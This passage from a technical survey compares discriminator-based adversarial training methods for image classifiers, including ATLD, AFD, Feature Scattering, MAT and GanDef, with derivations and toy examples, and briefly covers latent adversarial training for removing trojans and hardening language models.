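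The split holds only while $D$ is fixed, because perturbing the images changes $P$ and therefore the best discriminator. If each step is exact and the classifier stays the same, alternating between the two steps never lowers the objective, but it may stop at an attack and a discriminator that are each optimal given the other but not jointly optimal. At the start, with no perturbation, $P$ equals $Q$ and the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so no direction is better than another. The first LMAEs therefore depend on the discriminator's random initial weights.

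### The single step

To find each LMAE, Qian and colleagues approximate the discriminator's score by a linear function of the perturbation $r = x'-x$:

$$\log D(f(x+r)) \approx \log D(f(x)) + g^\top r, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log D(f(x)).$$

Only $g^\top r = \sum_i g_i r_i$ depends on $r$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint, each $r_i$ can take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the sum is largest when every $r_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. This gives

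$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \log D(f(x))\big),$$

and the predicted gain is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. Qian and colleagues reach the same step through a more general result. For an $\ell_p$ constraint, a Lagrange multiplier argument gives

$$r_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1.$$

For $p=2$ this is a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, the fraction becomes 1, and only the sign remains.

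The method perturbs the input using the FGSM formula, with the discriminator's score in place of the classifier's loss. Its advantage over PGD is speed. Qian and colleagues report about 21.6 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.9 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

The sign function also discards the size of the gradient. When the discriminator can barely distinguish clean from perturbed features, the gradient is close to zero, but the step still uses the whole budget. The step's direction may then depend mostly on arbitrary details of the discriminator's weights.

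### Does ignoring the label avoid the decision boundary?

Qian and colleagues argue that LMAEs aren't biased toward the decision boundary because the search for them uses no labels. This argument comes from Zhang and Wang's *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019). They also object that using labels can cause label leaking. If the perturbation correlates strongly with the true class, the network can learn to predict the class from the perturbation instead of the image.

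The search does not use $y$, but it does use $f$, which training with labels has shaped. This is easiest to see with a linear discriminator, whose raw score is $w^\top f(x) + c$. Writing $J_f$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the two attacks take steps in the directions

$$\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_f^\top w\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_f^\top (w_k - w_y)\big).$$

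The perturbation that fools the discriminator has the same direction as an attack that pushes an image of class $y$ toward class $k$ whenever $w$ points along $w_k - w_y$. Because the same $w$ applies to every image, the discriminator perturbation then moves images of class $y$ straight toward the boundary between the two classes and images of class $k$ directly away from it.

In a one-dimensional example, the feature is the input itself, with one class at $-0.5$ and an equally large one at $+0.5$. The classifier's boundary is at 0, and the attacker may move each point by up to $\epsilon=0.6$. An attack on the classifier moves the left class to $+0.1$ and the right class to $-0.1$, so accuracy falls to 0%. An attack on a linear discriminator that scores larger values as more likely to be perturbed moves both classes to the right, to $+0.1$ and $+1.1$. The left class crosses the boundary but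 the right class moves further from it, so accuracy is 50%.

These moves are stable. With perturbed features at $+0.1$ and $+1.1$ and clean ones at $\pm0.5$, the best linear discriminator still gives higher scores to larger values, so the next attack round moves the points in the same direction. Moving both classes left is just as stable and harms the other class.

A nonlinear discriminator could make the attack stronger or weaker. The table shows two possibilities, each with one sign step, and gives the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between clean and perturbed features.

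| Loss that the attack raises | Left class moves to | Right class moves to | Accuracy | JS | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0% | ln 2 | 0.4 |
| Linear score, higher to the right | +0.1 | +1.1 | 50% | ln 2 | 0.6 |
| Nonlinear score, highest at 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0% | ln 2 | 0.4 |
| Nonlinear score, lowest at 0 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 100% | ln 2 | 0.6 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, $\ln 2$, in every row because no perturbed point lands on a clean one. ATLD's criterion therefore cannot distinguish an attack that defeats the classifier completely from one that causes no errors. If each class is spread out rather than a single point, the divergence in all four rows is still close to $\ln 2$, as long as the spread is small compared with 0.4.

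The third row reproduces the classifier attack only because a single step of 0.6 overshoots the peak at 0. An exact search would leave both classes at 0, on the boundary. Swapping the two classes can never be the uniquely best attack against any discriminator that receives only the feature. To be misclassified, the left class has to land between 0 and $+0.1$ and the right class between $-0.1$ and 0, and both classes can reach both intervals. If one landing point had a higher score than the other, the best attack would move both classes there.

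A class-conditional discriminator avoids this restriction because it also receives the label and can score each class separately. Its score can increase to the right for the left class and to the left for the right class, which gives the same perturbations as attacking the classifier. But it doesn't have to, because moving both classes outward yields the same divergence. The search for perturbations would also need the label. ATLD's discriminator is between the two types. It has additional outputs trained to predict the class, but the search uses only the output that separates clean from perturbed features.

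The toy figure in the ATLD paper supports the opposite view. It shows a small dataset after each kind of perturbation, overlaid with the boundary of a normally trained classifier. Below that, it shows the boundaries that result from training on the perturbed data. The LMAEs leave the shapes of the classes largely intact, and the boundary after ATLD training looks smooth and, in Qian and colleagues' words, "nearly optimal". The boundary after training with Zhang and Wang's Feature Scattering method looks less smooth.

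The figure shows that LMAEs can behave differently from PGD perturbations, but it is less clear that preserving the shape of the data is desirable in a training attack. In the one-dimensional case, the linear discriminator preserves the data's structure perfectly because it moves every point by the same amount. But it pushes half of the points across the boundary and gives the classifier no difficult examples from the other half. An attack that is unbiased toward the boundary can therefore also be weaker against the classifier.

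### Feature Scattering: transport between batches

Feature Scattering also perturbs images to move a set of features away from the clean ones, but it measures the distance without a discriminator. Zhang and Wang take a batch of $n$ clean images $x_i$ and their perturbed versions $x'_j$, and compute the cost of transporting one set of features into the other:

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i,x'_j), \qquad c(x_i,x'_j) = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)^\top f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2\,\|f(x'_j)\|_2}.$$

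Here $T$ is a transport plan between the images of the batch, in which every image sends or receives a fixed amount of probability. The cost is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two feature vectors but not their lengths. Zhang and Wang chose optimal transport because JS gives useless gradients when the sets of features do not overlap.

The algorithm starts each image at a random point in the ball, finds an approximate plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and takes one sign step of size $\epsilon$ that raises $\mathcal{D}$. It then trains the classifier on the perturbed images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

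Here too, once the plan $T$ is fixed, each image can be perturbed separately. The gradient for $x'_j$ is then $\sum_i T_{ij}\nabla c(x_i,x'_j)$, so each perturbed image moves away from the clean images that the plan matches it to. The plan plays the same role as the discriminator in ATLD, but a discriminator accumulates information over the whole dataset, whereas the plan covers only the images in one batch. Qian and colleagues set out to remove this limitation.

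The transport cost reflects distance, but maximising it doesn't favour the most harmful perturbations. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier attack has the smallest $W_1$ in the table, 0.4, although every point moves by 0.6. The attack swaps the two classes, so the optimal transport plan matches the left class's clean points with the right class's perturbed points. An attack that maximises $W_1$ would select the shift to the right or the outward move instead. Feature Scattering's cosine cost would give different numbers, but it also ignores which perturbed feature came from which image.

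Zhang and Wang tested how much the choice of perturbation matters by changing it and leaving the rest of the training as it was. Their results for CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Perturbation used in training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.3 | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| Classification loss, with labels | 86.9 | 56.0 | 51.2 |
| Transport, each image matched only to itself | 87.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
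| Transport, all images matched equally | 90.0 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| Transport, optimal plan | 90.0 | 70.5 | 62.4 |

The last three rows are the best evidence that relations between images help, since the optimal plan scores 13 points higher under PGD than a purely pointwise version, but much of that gain may not be real robustness. The last row also has the largest gap between PGD and CW, 8.1 points, while standard adversarial training in the same paper scores about the same under both (44.9% and 45.7%). Such a gap suggests gradient masking, as do Feature Scattering's low scores under RayS and AutoAttack.

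The comparison has another weakness. Even the one-step version with labels scores 11 points higher under PGD than standard adversarial training with seven steps. Something the variants share must contribute to their scores, and a plausible candidate is the strong label smoothing, which replaces the one-class targets with softer ones.

### Manifold Adversarial Training: a divergence around each image

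An earlier method comes from two of ATLD's authors, Shufei Zhang and Kaizhu Huang, and their collaborators. In Manifold Adversarial Training (MAT), which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Manifold Adversarial Learning*, the latent features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. The algorithm estimates the mean and covariance of each component from the features of labelled images. It then looks for the perturbation that most changes an image's place in this mixture, as measured by

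$$M(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{GM}(f(x)) \,\|\, P_{GM}(f(x+r))\big], \qquad \|r\|_2\le\sigma.$$

It is not entirely clear from the notation what the divergence compares, because the paper defines $P_{GM}(f(x))$ as the mixture's density at a single feature vector, which is a number, not a distribution. In practice, Zhang, Huang and colleagues match the Gaussian components one by one and use the sum of their KL divergences, which is an upper bound.

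Like the penalty in TRADES, this divergence is zero without a perturbation, and so is its gradient. MAT therefore uses the second-order approximation $M(r)\approx\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $r=0$. The approximation is largest when $r$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling the result. The algorithm gets each product from a difference of two gradients, without computing $H$, and one iteration is enough in practice.

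MAT compares the features of each image with those of its own perturbed version. Other images affect this comparison only through the class means and covariances. ATLD instead compares the clean features of a dataset with the perturbed ones.

MAT's perturbations are some evidence against the claim that ignoring the label avoids the boundary. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues displayed the perturbations for handwritten digits, a 3 had become an 8, a 7 a 9 and a 9 a 0. House numbers changed in the same way, for example from 66 to 00. Perturbations from other methods showed the same tendency less clearly, and those for CIFAR-10 photographs showed no visible pattern. MAT's search used no label for the image, yet its perturbations pointed toward other classes. This makes sense for a mixture with one component per class, since leaving one component often means approaching another. LMAEs come from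 a different measure, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a search without labels can still be biased toward the boundary.

### The link to distributionally robust optimisation

ATLD's search for the worst distribution resembles distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well on the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{U}$ around the data:

$$\min_\theta \max_{R\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

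Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite work by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi in which $\mathcal{U}$ is a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions reachable from the data within a limited average transport cost. Because the limit is on the average, some images may move far if others move little.

Standard adversarial training is a case of the same problem. Let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every distribution that results from moving each image by at most $\epsilon$ while keeping its label. Then the argument that split ATLD's problem into separate images also applies to the loss:

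$$\max_{R\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_R[L] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Pointwise attacks therefore already find the worst distribution of images for the classifier. ATLD allows the same movements of the images, but it maximises the divergence between features rather than the loss, on which the classifier's errors depend.

A low classification loss on LMAEs therefore doesn't provide the same guarantee as a low inner maximum in the min-max form. ATLD relies instead on its second training term, which reduces the divergence itself. Zhang and Wang state that Feature Scattering departs from the min-max form and classify it as bilevel optimisation, in which the perturbation and the classifier are optimised for different objectives.

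### Perturbing the activations directly

The name "latent adversarial training" (LAT) more often refers to a different method, which adds the perturbation to the hidden activations and leaves the input unchanged. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

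where $f$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $g$ is the rest. The attack raises the ordinary loss for one input at a time, and there is no discriminator.

With an LMAE, the perturbed features $f(x')$ always belong to an actual image in the ball, whereas $f(x)+\delta$ may not belong to any input. Casper and colleagues regard the latter as an advantage because they want to protect against failures whose triggers the developers have not found, and a search over activations may set off such a failure when a search over inputs would miss it. They do not expect an attacker to have access to the hidden layers. To keep the activations plausible, they clip each one to the range that occurs in the current batch.

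The size of a perturbation is harder to interpret in latent space than in pixel space. A pixel budget of $8/255$ allows the same change to the image for every network, but activations have no fixed scale. At the last hidden layer, a network could make a fixed budget negligible by multiplying all its features by a large constant, without becoming more robust to changes in the image.

In their image experiment, Casper and colleagues implanted trojans (wrong responses to particular triggers) in a ResNet-50, then fine-tuned the network on clean data. Compared with input-space adversarial training, LAT gave a better trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack that neither method had used in training. Its advantage was much smaller in text classification. In text generation, LAT removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another, and both methods made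 a trojan more persistent under some settings.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used perturbations that lower the loss on a specific harmful answer, and trained the language model to give a harmless one despite them. They perturbed four layers at once, only at prompt positions, with a separate $\ell_2$ limit for each layer. For Llama-3-8B, refusal training reduced the success rate of an automated search for adversarial prompt endings from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding perturbations of the word embeddings and hidden layers reduced it to 0.9%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

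Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps this design. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) perturbs hidden states to make answers less dependent on the wording of a question, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies such perturbations to statements about personality. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs eight PGD steps on four layers to train a model not to leak information. In all three, the perturbation works against the model's own answers rather than a discriminator. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to selected layers instead of searching for a perturbation.

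*Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) runs PGD on the features of an intermediate layer of an image classifier. It then separates robust from non-robust features with two small autoencoders, two classifiers and a loss that pushes the two kinds of feature apart. This resembles the aim of a discriminator, but none of these components learns to tell clean features from perturbed ones. The choice of layer greatly affected accuracy. Under a PGD attack computed without access to the added module, accuracy was 97.1% after training with perturbations at the first layer and 39.5% with perturbations at the third, although perturbing the third layer cut computing time by more than half.

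*CAVGAN* (2025) trains a discriminator on a language model's internal representations against a generator that perturbs them. This discriminator separates malicious from benign requests, whereas ATLD's separates perturbed from clean features.

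## The training game between classifier, discriminator and perturbations

In each training iteration, ATLD and AFD perturb a batch of images, train the discriminator on the resulting features, and update the classifier to make the discriminator do worse. ATLD perturbs the images to raise the discriminator's score and trains the classifier on the perturbed images. AFD perturbs the images to raise the classifier's loss, but uses them only to match features.

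### One iteration of ATLD

Qian and colleagues start from the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x^{\mathrm{adv}},y)\big] + \mathrm{JS}(P^*,Q),$$

where $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the LMAE for $x$, and $\theta$ contains the weights of both the feature map and the linear layer. The two terms have equal weight, with no coefficient to adjust the balance between them.

A discriminator with weights $\psi$ replaces the divergence. For $C$ classes it has $C+1$ outputs. The first, $D_0(v)$, is the estimated probability that the feature vector $v$ comes from a perturbed image, and the other $C$ outputs, $D_{1:C}(v)$, predict the image's class. For a single image, the losses are

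$$\begin{aligned}
L_f &= L(\theta,x^{\mathrm{adv}},y),\\
L_0 &= \log D_0(f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})) + \log\big(1-D_0(f(x))\big),\\
L_{1:C} &= \ell\big(D_{1:C}(f(x)),y\big) + \ell\big(D_{1:C}(f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})),y\big),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss on the discriminator's class outputs. ($L_0$ is written here in its correct form, not with the misprinted clean term.) One iteration then has three steps:

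1. One sign step that raises $\log D_0$ turns the clean image into the LMAE. No weights change.
2. The discriminator receives the features of the clean image and of the LMAE. Its weights $\psi$ change to raise $L_0$ and lower $L_{1:C}$.
3. The classifier's weights $\theta$ change to lower $L_f + L_0 + L_{1:C}$.

Qian and colleagues call this a three-player game between the perturbations, the discriminator and the classifier. The perturbations and the discriminator raise $L_0$, while the classifier lowers it. The discriminator and the feature map both lower $L_{1:C}$, so there is no competition over it.

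The main classification loss, $L_f$, uses only LMAEs, so the linear layer never trains on a clean image. In this objective, the labels of clean images affect the feature map only through the discriminator's class outputs.

Qian and colleagues call the perturbation step unsupervised because it uses no label. Labels still influence it through the feature map and through the discriminator, since $D_0$ is one output of the same network that learns to predict the class. Qian and colleagues note that the discriminator could do without the class outputs, but the feature map would still depend on labels through $L_f$.

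### One iteration of AFD

The discriminator in Bashivan and colleagues' AFD receives the class label along with the features and returns a raw score $s(v,y)$. A positive score means "clean" and a negative score means "perturbed", which is the opposite of ATLD's convention. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into the probability that the features are clean.

The losses use the softplus function, $S(t) = \log(1+e^t)$. The cross-entropy loss is $S(-s)$ when the correct answer is "clean" and $S(s)$ when it is "perturbed". For one image they are

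$$\begin{aligned}
L_C &= -\log p_y(x),\\
L_D &= S\big(-s(f(x),y)\big) + S\big(s(f(x'),y)\big),\\
L_F &= S\big(-s(f(x'),y)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The iteration runs as follows:

1. A version of PGD that adapts its step size searches for a perturbed image $x'$ with a high classification loss. This search uses the label.
2. The feature map and the linear layer change to lower $L_C$, the classification loss on the clean image.
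3. The discriminator changes to lower $L_D$, which makes it better at separating clean from perturbed features.
4. The feature map changes to lower $L_F$, which makes the perturbed features look clean to the discriminator. The linear layer stays as it is.

Each update has its own learning rate, and the ratio of these rates balances the losses in place of a weight. After a grid search on CIFAR-10, Bashivan and colleagues chose 0.5 for the last update and 0.1 for the other two.

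AFD trains the linear layer only on clean features, so the layer will classify a perturbed image correctly only if the last step has moved that image's features to where clean features of the same class lie. AFD therefore tests feature matching more directly than ATLD does. If the discriminator learned nothing, ATLD would still train its classifier on labelled perturbed images, whereas AFD would be left with ordinary training on clean images.

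The last step is also one-sided. $L_F$ contains only perturbed features, so no term pulls the clean features toward the perturbed ones, although the clean features still shift because both pass through the same weights. ATLD's $L_0$ pulls the two sets toward each other, since lowering $\log(1-D_0(f(x)))$ makes clean features look perturbed. The one-sided version interferes less with the clean features that the linear layer depends on.

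AFD's arrangement comes from domain adaptation, but Bashivan and colleagues point out two differences. In domain adaptation, the data the classifier must adapt to are normally fixed and usually have no labels. In AFD, the perturbed images change whenever the network does, and each keeps the label of the clean image it came from.

| | ATLD | AFD |
|---|---|---|
| What the perturbation maximises | Discriminator's score, $\log D_0(f(x'))$ | Classification loss |
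| Search for the perturbation | One sign step, without labels | Many steps, with labels |
| Where labels enter | Classification loss; discriminator's class targets | Perturbation; classification loss; discriminator's input |
| Inputs with a classification loss | LMAEs (both kinds for the discriminator's class outputs) | Clean images |
| What the discriminator sees | Features only | Features and the true class |
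| Features pushed to fool the discriminator | Clean and perturbed | Perturbed |

### Saturation

The feature map learns to fool the discriminator by following the discriminator's gradient. A successful discriminator can make this gradient very small.

If AFD's discriminator gives a perturbed feature vector a score of $-2$, it assigns probability $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ to "clean" and 0.88 to "perturbed", so it is right and fairly confident. In a plain minimax game, the feature map would raise the loss that the discriminator lowers, which is $S(s)$ for this vector. The derivative of $S(s)$ with respect to the score $s$ is $\sigma(s)$, or 0.12. In AFD, the feature map instead lowers $S(-s)$, whose derivative has magnitude $\sigma(-s)$, or 0.88.

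Both losses push the score upward, but AFD's pushes about seven times as hard. The difference grows as the discriminator becomes more confident:

| Score of a perturbed feature | Probability of "clean" | Gradient, plain minimax | Gradient, AFD | Gradient, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 |

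The plain minimax loss gives a weaker gradient the less clean a feature looks, so the features that most need to change get the least training signal. This problem is called saturation, and AFD uses the usual remedy from work on GANs.

The remedy is only partial. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the features is the factor in the table multiplied by the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the features. If small changes to a feature vector leave the score unchanged, that gradient is zero, and no choice of loss on the score will help.

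ATLD's objective is a plain minimax game in $L_0$. The classifier lowers $\log D_0(f(x^{\mathrm{adv}}))$, whose derivative with respect to the raw score is $1-D_0$, again 0.12 at $D_0 = 0.88$. ATLD is more prone to weak gradients than AFD would be with the same loss, because it chooses LMAEs to raise $D_0$, which moves features to where the gradient is weakest. Training doesn't stall completely, because $L_f$ still provides a gradient.

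The clean term is misprinted in the ATLD paper as $-\log D_0(f(x))$, which is a poor loss for the discriminator but happens to be the non-saturating loss for the classifier. For a clean feature vector with $D_0 = 0.12$, its gradient is 0.88, compared with 0.12 for the correct minimax term.

### The Wasserstein variant of AFD

The Wasserstein version of AFD, AFD-WGAN, drops the softplus functions from both discriminator losses:

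$$L_D = -s(f(x),y) + s(f(x'),y), \qquad L_F = -s(f(x'),y).$$

The gradient with respect to the score is now 1 in magnitude everywhere. The perturbation step and the classification loss stay the same.

In the appendix that gives these losses, $L_F$ contains the clean image $x$ instead of $x'$. As written, this loss would train the feature map to raise the scores of clean features, as the discriminator already does, and the gap would widen. This must be a mistake, since the corresponding loss in the main text contains $x'$.

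The Wasserstein estimate needs a limit on how steep the score may be. AFD sets this limit with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For CIFAR-10, Bashivan and colleagues also used a gradient penalty, which directly discourages scores that are too steep or too flat.

Unlike JS, the Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the features. A network could therefore halve the distance without changing its predictions by halving all its features and doubling the weights of the linear layer. AFD has a normalisation layer at the output of the feature map, which should prevent this.

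In most of Bashivan and colleagues' tests, AFD-WGAN did better than standard AFD, and they suggest two possible reasons. One is that its gradients do not vanish when the discriminator becomes too good. Standard AFD already avoids the saturation of the minimax loss, so this can help only where the score is still flat. The other is that AFD-WGAN avoids mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. In AFD, the equivalent would be a feature map that uses only a few latent dimensions for perturbed images.

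### One cluster per class

A trained classifier places the features of each class in a separate cluster, so the distributions $P$ and $Q$ each have as many peaks, or modes, as there are classes. This can make a single discriminator fail in two ways.

The discriminator may learn to separate clean from perturbed features in some clusters but not in others. If there are ten equally large classes and clean and perturbed features never overlap, the true Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If the discriminator separates them perfectly in one class and outputs one half in the other nine, its average loss is $0.9\ln 2 = 0.624$. The JS estimate is 0.069, a tenth of the true value, and the accuracy is 55%. In the nine classes where the output is constant, the feature map receives no gradient from the discriminator.

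The other failure affects even a perfect discriminator, because an attack can swap the features of two classes without changing the overall distribution. For example, if two equally large classes have features at $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ and the attack swaps them, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, even though clean and perturbed features don't overlap within either class.

A class-conditional discriminator such as AFD's sees the swap, because it compares perturbed features of class $y$ only with clean features of class $y$. At its best, it measures the average of the divergences within the classes:

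$$\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{JS}(P_y,Q_y) \;\ge\; \mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of images in class $y$, and $P_y$ and $Q_y$ are the distributions of that class's perturbed and clean features. The inequality holds because JS is jointly convex, which means that mixing the classes can hide differences but cannot create them. In the swap example, the left side is $\ln 2$ and the right side is zero.

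ATLD's class outputs address the first failure, since they force the discriminator's hidden layers to represent all the classes. They help less directly with the second. $D_0$ still receives only the features and outputs one half after a swap. However, each of the two points then contains clean images of one class and perturbed images of the other, so the class outputs cannot classify the images reliably and $L_{1:C}$ stays high. The feature map is also trained to lower $L_{1:C}$, which discourages the swap. $L_f$ alone would not discourage it, because a linear layer trained only on perturbed images could learn the swapped positions.

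AFD's discriminator takes the label as part of its input, so it cannot be applied directly to a test image, whose true class is unknown. ATLD's $D_0$ does not have this limitation.

### AFD's discriminator

The discriminator in AFD is small compared with its classifier, a ResNet-18. Its three fully connected layers use Leaky ReLU activations, with 64 units each for MNIST and 512 for the other datasets. A projection layer then combines the result with the label through a dot product. If $h(v)$ is the output of the last hidden layer, the usual form of such a score is

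$$s(v,y) = e_y^\top h(v) + w^\top h(v) + b.$$

Each class $y$ has its own vector $e_y$, but all classes share $w$, $b$ and the hidden layers, which make up most of the weights. Bashivan and colleagues describe this as training a different discriminator for each class. Because of the shared weights, a class with few images in a batch can benefit from what the discriminator learns about the others.

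A comparison of designs on MNIST supports both depth and the use of labels. With the projection layer, increasing the number of fully connected layers from one to three raised accuracy under PGD from 86.0% to 97.0%. Without the projection layer, three layers reached 90.7%. The comparison covers one easy dataset, so it does not show how large either effect would be on photographs.

### Training cost

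The epoch times given earlier for ATLD and for adversarial training with seven PGD steps were measured on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, on which Feature Scattering took 25 minutes and 14 seconds per epoch.

ATLD needs one gradient computation to perturb an image where PGD needs seven, but it takes only a quarter less time. The discriminator probably takes up much of the remaining time. Qian and colleagues based it on a wide residual network, like the classifier, and each update uses both clean images and LMAEs. They trained for 400 epochs of 21.6 minutes each, or about six days.

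Unlike ATLD, AFD spends much more time on its attack than on its discriminator. On two V100 cards, its epochs took 31% longer than those of adversarial training and 4% longer than those of TRADES. Bashivan and colleagues explain that generating the adversarial examples takes most of the time, so making three weight updates per batch instead of one adds relatively little. Their CIFAR-10 training ran for 300 epochs. The ATLD and AFD papers use different networks, attacks and hardware, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

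### A discriminator on the logits: GanDef

The idea of training a classifier against such a discriminator is older than ATLD and AFD. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, placed the discriminator after the linear layer, where it receives the logits $z$. With $u$ indicating whether an input is clean or perturbed, the game is

$$\min_{\text{classifier}}\;\max_{\text{discriminator}}\; \mathbb{E}[-\log q_C(z|x)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[-\log q_D(u|z)].$$

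The first term is the classification loss on clean and PGD-perturbed images. The second expectation is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, which the discriminator is trained to lower and the classifier to raise. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the best discriminator has a loss of $\ln 2 - \mathrm{JS}$, where $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and perturbed logits. The classifier therefore in effect minimises $\gamma$ times this divergence along with the classification loss. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives adversarial training on both clean and perturbed images.

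Logits are a simpler target than features. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten, and they fully determine the predicted label, so the discriminator cannot use feature differences that don't affect the output.

When the first version of GanDef was trained on MNIST, its accuracy on clean images fluctuated far more than that of other methods. Liu and colleagues attributed this to an overly strong penalty. They made training much more stable by applying the penalty only to the logits of perturbed images when updating the classifier. AFD's $L_F$ has the same one-sided form, but GanDef keeps the minimax loss, which can saturate.

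Liu and colleagues' proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and in its ideal solution the logits carry no information about whether an input was perturbed. Training did not reach that solution in practice, because when they reused the discriminator to detect adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, it worked well enough to raise accuracy under attack substantially. It could not have done this if the logits for clean and perturbed inputs had matched.

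*ZK-GanDef* (2019) also trains a discriminator to separate the logits of original and perturbed images. It claims an advantage over methods that only encourage small and smooth logits, because its discriminator pushes the classifier toward features that a perturbation does not change.

### Gradient reversal and auxiliary class outputs

The method closest to AFD is Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning (DIAL), which Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, developed at about the same time as ATLD. They add a discriminator to an existing form of adversarial training:

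$$L_{\mathrm{DIAL}} = L_{\mathrm{nat}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{rob}} - r\big(L^d_{\mathrm{nat}} + L^d_{\mathrm{adv}}\big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the classification loss on clean images. $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is either the classification loss on perturbed images or the penalty from TRADES. The last two terms are the discriminator's losses on clean and perturbed features.

The discriminator should lower its own losses, so the minus sign must apply only to the feature map. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks does this by passing features forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. The same backward pass then trains the discriminator to tell the features apart and trains the feature map to make them harder to tell apart, whereas AFD needs separate updates.

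Gradient reversal implements the plain minimax game, so a perturbed feature with a score of $-2$ again produces a factor of only 0.12, multiplied by $r$. Levi and colleagues start with a small $r$ and increase it gradually during training.

Setting $r=0$ in the version of DIAL with the TRADES penalty gives TRADES itself, so comparing the two isolates the discriminator's effect. In Levi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the discriminator from three versions of DIAL lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The discriminator's contribution is modest, but these classifiers already trained on perturbed images, so it had less to add than in AFD.

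Class-Aware Domain Adaptation (CADA) is closer to a combination of AFD and ATLD. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, perturb images with PGD and, like AFD, train the main classifier's last layer only on clean ones. Their discriminator has four fully connected layers and, like ATLD's, additional outputs that predict the class, although these train only on perturbed features. The discriminator uses a squared error instead of the cross-entropy:

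$$L_{\mathrm{ada}} = \big(h_d(f(x))-1\big)^2 + h_d(f(x'))^2.$$

The text says that the discriminator maximises this loss and the feature map minimises it. This must be the wrong way round, because the loss is zero when the discriminator is always right, and an earlier formula in the paper assigns the roles correctly. In practice, Hou and colleagues train the feature map by switching the labels "clean" and "perturbed", as is usual in GAN training.

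Song and colleagues' older method, ATDA, pursues the same goal without a discriminator. According to Levi and colleagues, it adds three fixed penalties to the classification losses on clean and perturbed images. The first matches the covariances of the two distributions, the second matches their means using maximum mean discrepancy, and the third keeps each class compact and separate from the others. Fixed penalties cannot lag behind the classifier as a discriminator can, but they do not adapt to the differences that remain.

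### Separating features instead of matching them

Two later designs divide the information in an image between several components. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder reconstructs a clean image from them. The discriminator learns to predict which type of attack produced the image, while the encoder learns to push this prediction toward a constant vector that favours no attack.

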